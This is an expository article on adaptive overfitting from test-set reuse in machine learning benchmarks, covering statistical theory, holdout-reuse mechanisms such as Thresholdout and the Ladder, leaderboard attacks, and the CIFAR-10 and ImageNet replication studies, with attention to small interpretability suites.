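# Adaptive overfitting in machine learning benchmarks, and whether the reassuring evidence holds for interpretability suites

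## Test sets, reuse and interpretability suites

Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of a test score that arises when researchers choose or change a method in light of earlier results on the same test set. Textbooks have warned about it since the 1970s, and the risk is widespread in machine learning because researchers compare methods on public test sets that they reuse for years. So far, though, the effect appears mild. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, and attributed the lower scores on them to harder images rather than to reuse. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined over a hundred contests on the competition platform Kaggle and also found little overfitting.

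Those benchmarks are large. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain or locate what a neural network computes, have begun to build their own, and many of these are small. It is not clear whether the reassuring evidence applies to them.

### Training, validation and test data

A model can do well on the examples it was trained on by memorising them, so researchers split their data. They fit the model on a training set and often use a separate validation set to pick hyperparameters, the settings that fitting does not determine, such as the size of the network. They use a test set to estimate how well the finished method will do on new examples. A holdout is any data that researchers keep out of training for this kind of estimate.

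Splitting data into training and test sets is an old practice. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) credit Woody Bledsoe with what may be the first such split. He had handwritten characters from 50 people, trained on those from 40 of them, and tested on those from the other 10, with an error rate of about 60%.

The reason a test set works is elementary statistics. Suppose a method would give the right answer on a fraction p of all the examples in some distribution. Draw n examples independently from that distribution, and the method's accuracy on them will be p on average. It will miss p by some amount on any particular draw, and the typical size of the miss is the standard error:

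$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a method is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 4 percentage points with 100 test examples, 2 points with 400 and 0.4 points with 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. The measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy for about 95 out of 100 randomly drawn test sets.

This number is trustworthy only if three conditions hold, and all three are harder to meet with small benchmarks. One is that the examples are independent. Models tend to get questions that share a passage or template all right or all wrong, so a thousand such questions may provide only as much information as a hundred independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors that account for this clustering can be more than three times as large as naive ones.

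Sample size also matters. The two-standard-errors rule relies on the average of many results following a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this approximation becomes unreliable below a few hundred examples. For example, if a method gets 30 out of 30 right, putting its measured accuracy into the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its true accuracy.

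The last condition is that the method does not depend on the test examples. Reuse destroys this one.

### One researcher, twenty settings

Suppose a researcher tries twenty values of a hyperparameter on a test set of 400 examples. Unknown to her, the hyperparameter makes no difference, and every version of her method is right 80% of the time. The scores scatter around 80%, mostly between 76% and 84%, and she keeps the version with the highest score.

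If the errors in the twenty scores are independent, the highest score is on average about 1.87 standard errors, or 3.7 points, above the truth. So she reports about 83.7% for a method that will score 80% on new data. Each score was an unbiased estimate when she computed it, but the one she reports is biased because she picked it for being high. Statisticians call this expected excess "selection bias". Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the same problem with a cartoon about jelly beans, in which one colour will pass the usual threshold for a significant link with acne if enough colours are tested.

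So far she has only picked the highest scorer from a list she fixed in advance. The adaptive part starts the next day, when she tries twenty small variations on the winner. The variations share most of the winner's predictions, including those that were correct by luck on these 400 examples, so their scores start near 83.7% rather than 80%, and the best of them will probably score higher still. Each evaluation whose result she sees is a query to the holdout. After enough queries, her method depends partly on the test set, and the standard error formula no longer applies because it assumes she chose the method without seeing test results.

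The story overstates the danger in two ways. Twenty versions of one method usually get mostly the same examples right and wrong, so their scores differ less by chance and picking the highest inflates the result less. Real settings also differ in quality, so choosing by test score often picks out a method that is truly better. The inflation also depends heavily on sample size. With 10,000 examples instead of 400, it would have been about 0.75 points on the first day.

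Any of this can happen even if she is careful and honest. A research field does the same thing collectively when it publishes test scores, builds on the method that scored best and tests again. Richard Duda and Peter Hart called it "training on the testing data" in their 1973 textbook. Hardt and Recht quote that passage beside much later advice from another textbook to keep the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over. They remark that practice is nothing like this, and that researchers often evaluate on popular test sets tens of thousands of times. One compromise, which Kaggle uses, is to divide the test data in two. Contestants see their scores on a public test set throughout the contest, and the organisers decide the winner on a private test set that no one has received feedback from.

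### What a lower score on new data can mean

The natural check for adaptive overfitting is to collect a new test set and see whether scores fall. A fall is hard to interpret by itself, however, and Recht and colleagues separate three things that could cause it. Call the old test set S and the distribution it came from D. Call the new test set S′ and its distribution D′, since even a careful attempt to repeat the original collection may end up with slightly different data. Writing A for a method's accuracy, measured on a test set or expected over a distribution, the difference between the old score and the new one is

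$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

(Recht and colleagues write this with error rates, which reverses the signs.)

The adaptivity gap, A_S − A_D, is how far the score on the reused test set exceeds what the method would get on fresh data from the same distribution. It is rarely exactly zero, even for a method that nobody tuned, because the old test set is a finite sample. Without reuse, these chance differences average out over methods, but selecting methods by their scores on the test set pushes the gap upwards. The distribution gap, A_D − A_D′, is the change in expected accuracy because the new data are harder or easier, not because of chance or tuning. The remaining term, A_D′ − A_S′, is ordinary sampling error in the new test set, and the standard error formula covers it because no one has tuned anything on the new examples.

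The model with the best original ImageNet score in Recht and colleagues' study fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new test set. That set had 10,000 images, enough for a 95% confidence interval of at most one point either way, so sampling error cannot explain a drop of nearly eleven points. One model's scores are not enough to tell how much of the rest comes from adaptive overfitting and how much from a difference in distribution between the two test sets. Recht and colleagues had to compare many models, some much more recent than others, before they could argue that the distribution gap caused most of the drop.

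The same ambiguity affects private test sets that are designed to differ from the public ones. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included names and objects in one of the private test sets that never occur in the public one. This is a sensible test of generalisation, but a lower score on the private set may reflect a distribution gap, an adaptivity gap or both.

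### Leaked answers and wrong metrics

Two other problems are often called overfitting to a benchmark, but they are worth distinguishing from adaptive overfitting because the remedies differ.

Test data leaks when test examples get into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an extreme example. After answering a test question, the language model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes goes on to write out other questions and answers from the same test set that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark this way. Marking every leaked example wrong lowers the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, since the model could surely have solved some of those problems without the leak, so the 16.6-point drop is better read as an upper bound on what the detected leaks contributed.

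Keeping a test set private does not prevent adaptive overfitting if the organisers return a score for each submission, because researchers can tune to the scores without seeing any test examples. Secrecy also does not stop every form of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five routes by which answers can reach a model, and holding out the test set closes only the most direct one. A model may, for instance, have read the documents on which the questions were based, or look up the answers during the test.

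Developers sometimes target a benchmark by training on examples like those in it, without using the test items. This practice, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls "benchmaxxing", is a grey area. The model Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of 89 coding tasks in their original form and 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. The 15.8-point drop can't be read as an adaptivity gap, because the changed tasks are a different distribution and may be harder.

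Metric validity, the degree to which a score reflects the quality researchers care about, is a separate problem that fresh data can't fix. New examples from the same distribution therefore offer a rough way to tell the problems apart. They should lower a score inflated by reuse or leaked items, but not one that is high because the metric measures the wrong thing.

### What interpretability methods produce

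An interpretability method takes a trained neural network and returns an object meant to show what the network represents or computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys many kinds of method. The three that matter most here all start from activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from the activations at one layer. Researchers score it by its accuracy on labelled examples that it did not train on, so the standard error formula applies. Validity is harder to establish. Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

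A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them, proposed as the part that carries out a particular task. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Nobody knows the true list of things a language model represents, so researchers have to evaluate the dictionary with indirect measures. One is the accuracy of a probe that may use only a handful of the dictionary's directions. Indirect measures can fail badly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found two commonly used measures that, at some settings, gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained.

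An interpretability suite is a fixed collection of tasks, models and metrics for comparing interpretability methods. For example, one task in the circuit track of MIB uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". The benchmark pairs this with an altered sentence in which Mary does the giving, so the right answer becomes "John". To score a proposed circuit, MIB runs the model on the original sentence but overwrites every component outside the circuit with the value that component takes on the altered sentence. If the circuit accounts for the model's answer, the model should still give "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

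To put a number on this, let m be the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component overwritten. Say, with invented numbers, that m is 4 for the intact network, −2 with everything overwritten and 2.5 when only the circuit is left alone. Then f is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75: the circuit recovers three quarters of the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues repeat the measurement for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections up to all of them. One of their two summary scores is the area under the resulting curve, which keeps a lucky choice of circuit size from deciding the ranking.

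Faithfulness is a ratio rather than a share of right answers, so p(1−p)/n no longer gives its variance. But it is still measured on a finite sample of sentences and varies with that sample, and a researcher can still adjust the method after seeing the score. For an SAE alone, she chooses the layer, the dictionary size, how strongly to favour sparsity and the architecture. Some metrics also have reseed noise, meaning that the score changes when someone scores the same object again with a different random seed, and a researcher can select on this noise just as easily.

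Mueller and colleagues note that repeatedly studying the same tasks can lead to hill-climbing on narrow distributions, and they included two tasks because interpretability researchers had not already studied them extensively.

It is still unclear how much inflation to expect, and the image benchmarks can answer this only if we know why they held up. One obvious possible reason is size, since their test sets contain thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points to the similarity of models trained on the same benchmark, which leaves tuning little noise to exploit. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work showing that a task with many classes is harder to overfit through its scores than one with two. Another common explanation is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best. *How Reusable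 Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores at once, as interpretability suites generally do.

Many interpretability suites have few tasks and small evaluation sets, and the methods tested on them have many adjustable settings. But few research groups use these suites, which should mean fewer queries. Whether the reassuring results from large benchmarks extend to them depends on which features of those benchmarks produced the results, and whether interpretability suites share those features.

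## What theory says about reusing a test set

A test set of a few thousand examples can reliably score a million methods if researchers choose them all before seeing any results. If they choose methods based on earlier scores, its scores can be badly misleading after a few thousand queries. Theorists have worked out the worst-case effect of choosing methods this way and have designed ways of releasing scores that reduce it.

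### Methods chosen in advance

Take a method that someone picked without using the test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that its accuracy on n test examples misses its true accuracy by more than a margin α:

$$\Pr\left(|A_S - A_D| > \alpha\right) \le 2e^{-2\alpha^2 n}$$

This is true for any method and any n, because the inequality does not rely on a bell curve.

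The step from one method to k methods uses the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than α is at most 2k·exp(−2α²n). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start their analysis of competition leaderboards from the same formula. Setting it equal to a tolerable failure probability β and solving for n gives

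$$n = \frac{\ln(2k/\beta)}{2\alpha^2}$$

To keep every score within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, a benchmark needs 738 examples for one method, 1,659 for a hundred and 3,501 for a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of methods requires about 460 more examples. In general, the number of examples must be of order log(k)/α², where k is the number of methods and α is the allowed error.

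The formula is conservative. For the researcher with twenty settings and 400 examples, it allows errors of up to 9.1 points, while the expected inflation from picking her best score was 3.7 points. But the guarantee covers all twenty scores at once and holds regardless of how the methods' errors are related.

### Why adaptive choice breaks the derivation

Like the standard error formula, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies once the researcher chooses her next method in light of a score.

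The union bound still works if it covers every method she might have tried. Suppose she learns only whether each new method beat the old one. She has one possible first method, two possible second methods (one for each answer), four possible third methods, and so on. These methods form a tree, and someone who knew how she reacts to each answer could draw it before collecting any test data, so the union bound covers every method on it. But the tree contains about 2^k methods, and the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k. The required n is therefore of order k/α² instead of log(k)/α², which is no better than collecting a fresh test set for every query.

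Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the linear growth is real, not just the result of a wasteful proof, if the researcher sees exact averages on the test set. They also note that a single round of adaptivity is enough, so it can happen even if she fixes all her queries but the last in advance.

### An attack by majority vote

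Blum and Hardt give a simple demonstration. An attacker wants a high score on a two-class test set and knows nothing about the task. She proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k random labellings, each made by flipping a coin for every test example.
2. Look at the scores and keep the labellings that did better than chance.
3. For each test example, take the majority vote of the labellings she kept, and submit the result.

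Suppose k = 100 and the test set has 50 examples. A random labelling gets 50% right on average, with a standard error of 7.1 points. About half of the 100 labellings score above 50%, and those average 55.6%. They give the attacker about 50 votes on each test example, each right with probability 0.556. She can expect 27.8 correct votes, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and needs more than 25 for the majority to be right. The expected count is 0.8 standard deviations above 25, so the majority vote is right on about 79% of the test examples, though its expected accuracy on new data is still 50%.

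With 10,000 test examples, the same attack achieves very little. The standard error of a random labelling's accuracy is now half a percentage point, so the labellings she keeps average only 50.4%, and their vote scores about 52%.

The general approximation is

$$\text{apparent accuracy} \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result depends only on the ratio of queries to test examples, so an attacker facing 10,000 examples needs 20,000 submissions to reach 79%. The table compares the vote with simply reporting the best of the k random labellings, which involves selection but no adaptive step. The true accuracy is 50% throughout.

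| Test examples | Random labellings | Best single labelling | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 68% | 79% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 73% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% |

The best single labelling's advantage grows with √(log(k)/n), as the union bound suggests, while the vote's advantage grows with √(k/n) until it nears its maximum. The union bound applies to the random labellings because the attacker could have written them all down before seeing any scores. It doesn't apply to the final vote, which depends on those scores.

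Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score became more misleading as the number of submissions rose, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is too fine to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works with any rounding finer than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 examples.

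### Adding noise to the scores

A benchmark's organiser can do better than this by not releasing exact scores. The main tool comes from research on privacy. A procedure M that takes a dataset and returns a partly random answer is differentially private if, for any two datasets S₁ and S₂ that differ in one example and any set O of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(S_1) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S_2) \in O] + \delta$$

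With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, swapping one person's record for another's can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about 1.105. The definition was meant for data such as medical records, from which an outsider should be able to learn about the population but not about any individual.

Overfitting to a test set is a similar problem, since the majority vote works by extracting information about individual test labels. If the scores are differentially private, replacing one test example with a fresh draw from the same distribution would have left the researcher with almost the same method, so the method can't be much better suited to the old example than to the fresh one. The resulting bound, which Dwork and colleagues describe as folklore, is that the adaptivity gap is on average at most e^ε − 1 + δ, or about 5 points for ε = 0.05 and negligible δ. Their contribution was to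 show that the gap is also small with high probability, which is needed to cover a long series of queries.

Two further properties make this useful for research. Anything the researcher does with private answers is also private, so nobody has to model how she thinks. And the total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions she asks.

Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, explain how this determines the sample size needed. Keeping k answers private at level ε on a test set of n examples requires adding noise of about √k/(nε) to each answer. To keep overfitting below α, the organiser sets ε to about α. The noise should also be no larger than α, so √k/(nα) must be at most α, which means n must be at least about √k/α². That was the standard result for about a decade. Gribelyuk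 and colleagues then found a mechanism that needs only about √k/α + 1/α² examples, which nearly matches the best known lower bound, and verified their results in the proof checker Lean.

Answering 10,000 queries to within 5 points would take 4 million examples with fresh data for every query, 40,000 with the standard noise method and 2,400 with the new mechanism. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large, so they only show how the methods scale.

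### How much any organiser can achieve

For a fixed accuracy, square-root growth in the test set size n is close to the best possible. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient procedure can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries in general. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, then lowered the limit to order n². Accurate answers to k adaptive queries can therefore require n of order √k, whichever efficient procedure the organiser uses.

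In the proofs, an analyst uses the answers to work out which examples are in the organiser's hidden sample. The technique comes from fingerprinting codes, which watermark films so that pirates can still be traced after mixing their copies. In the proofs, the hidden examples take the place of the pirates. The analyst also encrypts her queries so that the organiser can evaluate them only on examples in the sample. Once she has identified nearly all of those examples, she can ask a question whose answer is "yes" for them and "no" for almost everything else. The organiser cannot distinguish this question from one whose answer is "yes" everywhere, and so answers it incorrectly.

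The analyst in these proofs is very unusual. She knows the distribution the data came from because she designed it, and she hid the encryption keys inside the examples. She may ask any yes-or-no question about an example, however artificial. The proofs also assume that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most cryptography needs) and that the data have many dimensions. With few dimensions, a large sample would cover the whole distribution and there would be nothing to overfit. Steinke and Ullman also prove a version that needs no cryptographic assumption and applies to organisers with unlimited computing power, but it requires on the order of n² dimensions.

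Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, object that someone who already knows the distribution has little reason to ask questions about it. They split the adversary into one part that chooses the distribution and another that asks the questions, with no information passing between them. The limit of order n² still holds for organisers with limited computing power, although the proof now needs a stronger assumption, public-key cryptography. The result therefore doesn't depend on the analyst knowing the distribution in advance, but she still asks questions that no one would ask while trying to improve a classifier.

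Noise is essential only against an analyst with unlimited computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that such an analyst can make any deterministic procedure fail after roughly n queries. If the analyst has realistic computing power, a deterministic procedure can still handle about n² queries, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

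The square-root lower bound also applies beyond leaderboards that return one number per submission. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* builds on it to study benchmarks that return several numbers.

### Thresholdout

Noise on every score is wasteful if most of the researcher's methods do not overfit. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which uses the holdout mainly to check results from the training set. The researcher can do whatever she likes with the training data but reaches the holdout only through the algorithm. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each query, such as the accuracy of a classifier, Thresholdout does the following:

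1. It computes the value on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It checks whether the two values differ by more than T plus some random noise.
3. If they do not, it returns the training value. The researcher learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout value with fresh noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

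Say T is 4 points. A researcher whose classifier has 91% accuracy on the training set and 89% on the holdout gets the answer 91% and uses none of the budget. If the holdout accuracy is 80% instead, the answer is something like 80.6% and uses one unit of the budget. The noise on the threshold matters because without it, a researcher could make tiny changes to a borderline classifier and learn about individual holdout examples from when the answer flips.

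The required sample size n now depends on the total number of queries k mainly through the logarithm of k, as it would if the analyst had chosen them all in advance. It depends more strongly on B, the number of times she overfits to the training data. The number of queries can even be exponential in n, provided that B stays well below n².

Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data. They generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each, with 10,000 random attributes per example and labels independent of the attributes, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst followed a common procedure. She computed each attribute's correlation with the label in both sets and kept the attributes whose correlations had the same sign in both and were not too small. From these she picked the ones with the strongest training correlations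 and combined them into a classifier that gave each attribute an equal vote.

With 500 attributes, the classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout, but 50% on fresh data. The holdout did not reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used it to select attributes. When the analyst accessed the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy over 100 runs. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did carry a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout did not hide the real patterns.

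This demonstration of worst-case overfitting is the closest to normal practice, because the analyst isn't trying to cheat and checking features on held-out data sounds prudent. However, she checks 10,000 attributes against 10,000 holdout examples, a ratio that few benchmark users would reach.

The experiment also used much less noise than the proof requires. Suppose a researcher makes 100 queries, ten of which overfit, and wants every answer within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, the holdout would need about 14 million examples. They say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, but the guarantee as proved is still no help for a holdout of a few hundred examples.

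### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt took a different route. A leaderboard doesn't have to give an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. This weaker goal lets them avoid the hardness results. Their algorithm, the Ladder, has a step size η and works like this:

1. Score the new submission on the public test set.
2. If it beats the best released score by more than η, release the new score, rounded to a multiple of η, and record it as the best.
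3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

With a step of one point, a first submission at 80.3% appears as 80%. A second at 80.8% also appears as 80%, so the submitter can't tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. A third at 81.6% is more than one point above the displayed 80%, so it appears as 82%.

The proof returns to the tree of possible methods. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and every release is an improvement of at least about η, so there can be only about 1/η releases, however many submissions there are. Between releases the researcher learns nothing that would make her tree branch further. The logarithm of the tree's size is then about (1/η)·log(k/η) instead of k, and the union bound works again. A small step makes the released scores more precise but allows more branches. Balancing the two gives an error of order

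$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

By comparison, ordinary Kaggle scoring has an error of order √(k/n) under the majority-vote attack. The Ladder's dependence on the number of submissions is exponentially better, but its error bound shrinks only with the cube root of n, which is a weakness when there is little data. Leaving out the constant, the bound for 100 submissions is 0.11 with 10,000 test examples and 0.55 with 50, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Even for methods chosen in advance, no leaderboard can do better than order √(log(k)/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap between the Ladder's bound and this limit with a randomised version whose error shrinks with n^0.4 instead of the cube root of n.

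Choosing a step size before a competition starts is hard, so Blum and Hardt also propose a version that sets its own. It compares each new submission with the previous best one on every example, and requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference. Competing submissions tend to fail on the same examples, so this standard error is often small and the test can detect modest improvements. Blum and Hardt call the rule mainly heuristic, because the usual analysis of such a test assumes that the submissions don't depend on the data.

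This version held up well against the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, even after they adapted the attack to it. The bias was about as large as expected from picking the best of k random labellings. Each time a random submission sets a new best score, later ones become less likely to beat it, so the attacker gets only about log(k) useful answers.

Blum and Hardt then tested the Ladder on real submissions to Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams competed. The test set had 3,600 public and 8,400 private examples. They re-scored 1,785 submissions as if Kaggle had used the Ladder. Only the sixth and eighth places swapped in the private top ten, and three neighbouring entries changed order in the public top ten. None of these differences was statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, the top public entry differed significantly on the private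 data from only two of the other nine.

This shows that the Ladder would have done no harm, but not that it prevents overfitting. The contest had little overfitting to prevent, because scores on the public set were, if anything, slightly worse than on the private set. The teams had also been responding to ordinary Kaggle scores, and might have worked differently if most of their submissions had received no new score.

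### Where the Ladder fails

Many scientific contests have far less data. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, studied biomedical contests, where a dataset may come from a single clinical trial. They simulated a contest with 1,000 features and 120 samples, split about equally into training, public and final test sets, which left around 40 samples for the leaderboard. They shuffled the outcomes so that no feature was truly related to them. The score was the mean squared error, scaled so that always predicting the average gives about 1.

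Their first attack submits a separate model for each feature and combines the features with the best public scores. In their tests on real brain-scan data with shuffled outcomes, full disclosure of scores gave no protection against this attack, while the Ladder protected well. Once the Ladder has released its last new score, it shows the same score for every later model, so the attacker can't tell which of those models were good.

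The second attack exploits the release itself. The attacker submits the one-feature models one at a time and notes which one caused the last improvement. She keeps that feature, submits models that pair it with each of the others, and again notes the last improvement. After ten rounds of this, she has ten features that happen to fit the public test set. In the simulation, the Ladder's leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4 for the resulting model, while its expected error on the final test set was about 1.

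This does not contradict Blum and Hardt's theorem, which applies to scores between 0 and 1 and guarantees almost nothing at 40 samples. The attack also needs almost 10,000 submissions, so a daily cap would have stopped it, but Chaibub Neto and colleagues assume that the organisers set no limit. Instead of a limit, they propose making each released score less exact by averaging it over random resamples of the test set, and this variant did better than the original in their experiments. On the brain-scan data, a stricter test for improvement also reduced the overfitting. But with so few samples, even an occasional exact score reveals a lot about the test set.

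### What the bounds predict about ordinary research

These results describe the worst case, so they don't predict what happens when people try to build better models. An upper bound covers every possible analyst, including one who is trying to overfit, and a lower bound shows that some analyst can overfit. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting, but Roelofs and colleagues later found little overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle contests.

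Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, examined how useful the bounds are in practice by comparing them with the simplest safe approach, splitting the data into k parts and using a new part for each query. Even after they tightened the bounds considerably, noisy answers beat splitting only when the dataset and the number of adaptive queries were both large.

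Loose mathematics only partly explains why the bounds are pessimistic. Rogers and colleagues studied a mechanism that adds Gaussian noise to answers from 5,000 examples. When they constructed a deliberately harmful query, the resulting error was within a factor of 2.5 of their bound, even with 50,000 queries. The bound is therefore fairly realistic for an analyst who is trying to cause error, and its pessimism comes mostly from assuming such an analyst. They suggest that analysts instead guess how accurate their answers are and check the guesses on a separate holdout, with a penalty only when a guess fails.

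Real researchers also change course less often than the worst case allows. A researcher who tries twenty settings a day for a week makes 140 queries but only seven rounds of adaptive choices. Dwork and colleagues' method needs about r·log(k)/α² examples for r rounds, and *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) points out that anyone who knows the number of rounds can calculate an error bound before starting. But limiting the number of rounds doesn't protect the test set if the organiser publishes exact scores, because the majority vote attack needs only two rounds.

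Researchers may already protect themselves from overfitting to the test set. Blum and Hardt remark that people who use the holdout only to check whether a method scores well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder, though whether researchers do this is an empirical question.

The theory does predict well which benchmarks are at risk, namely those with small test sets. With 100 submissions, the majority-vote attacker gains 29 points on 50 test examples but only 2 points on 10,000. The size of the test set matters more than whether anyone intends to game it. On 50 examples, someone who reports the best of 100 random labellings overstates her accuracy by about 18 points, even with no adaptive step and no attack.

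## New test sets for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other benchmarks

By 2018 researchers had spent almost ten years choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. If reusing test images does as much harm in practice as it can in theory, these classifiers should do much worse on fresh images, and the newest should lose the most accuracy because they followed the longest period of tuning. Recht and colleagues collected fresh images to check. Every classifier did worse on them, but the newer and better ones generally lost less accuracy than the older ones.

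### Repeating the original data collection

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and 10,000 of them form the test set. Its makers picked the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. They documented the process well and left unused pictures under every keyword, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) could repeat the procedure on the same source in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*

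They first traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword. The mix of keywords is odd in places (the most common one for airplanes is "stealth bomber"), so they matched the proportions of the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover over 95% of the dataset. One author picked about 9,000 candidate images, as students had done for the original dataset, and a second author reviewed them, as the original researchers had done. After removing near-duplicates, they sampled 2,000 images for the new test set, CIFAR-10.1, and ran no classifier on any of them until the set was finished.

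ImageNet was harder to replicate. Recht and colleagues modeled their new test set on ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, which is the test set in practice because most papers both tune and report scores on it. Almost all of the original images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they searched Flickr for pictures from the period just after the original collection ended. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet. This gave them 208,145 candidate images.

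Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the class. The grids included some original validation images, so the same workers rated old and new pictures. For each class, Recht and colleagues sorted the original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. They checked the images by hand and replaced unsuitable ones in 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed statues or museum models, a larger share than in the original set. The finished set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

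### Lower scores in nearly the same order

In their 2018 study, Recht and colleagues tested 30 models on CIFAR-10.1. In their 2019 study, they tested 34 on CIFAR-10.1 and more than 60 on ImageNetV2. The models ranged from methods that predate deep learning to the best networks of 2018, and the researchers used published code and already trained networks where they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, and by roughly 11 to 14 from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. The table gives a few of their results.

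| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
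| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

A straight line describes the relationship between old and new scores well. In percentage points, the fitted lines are

$$A_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,A_{\text{orig}} - 72.7 \quad \text{(CIFAR-10)}$$

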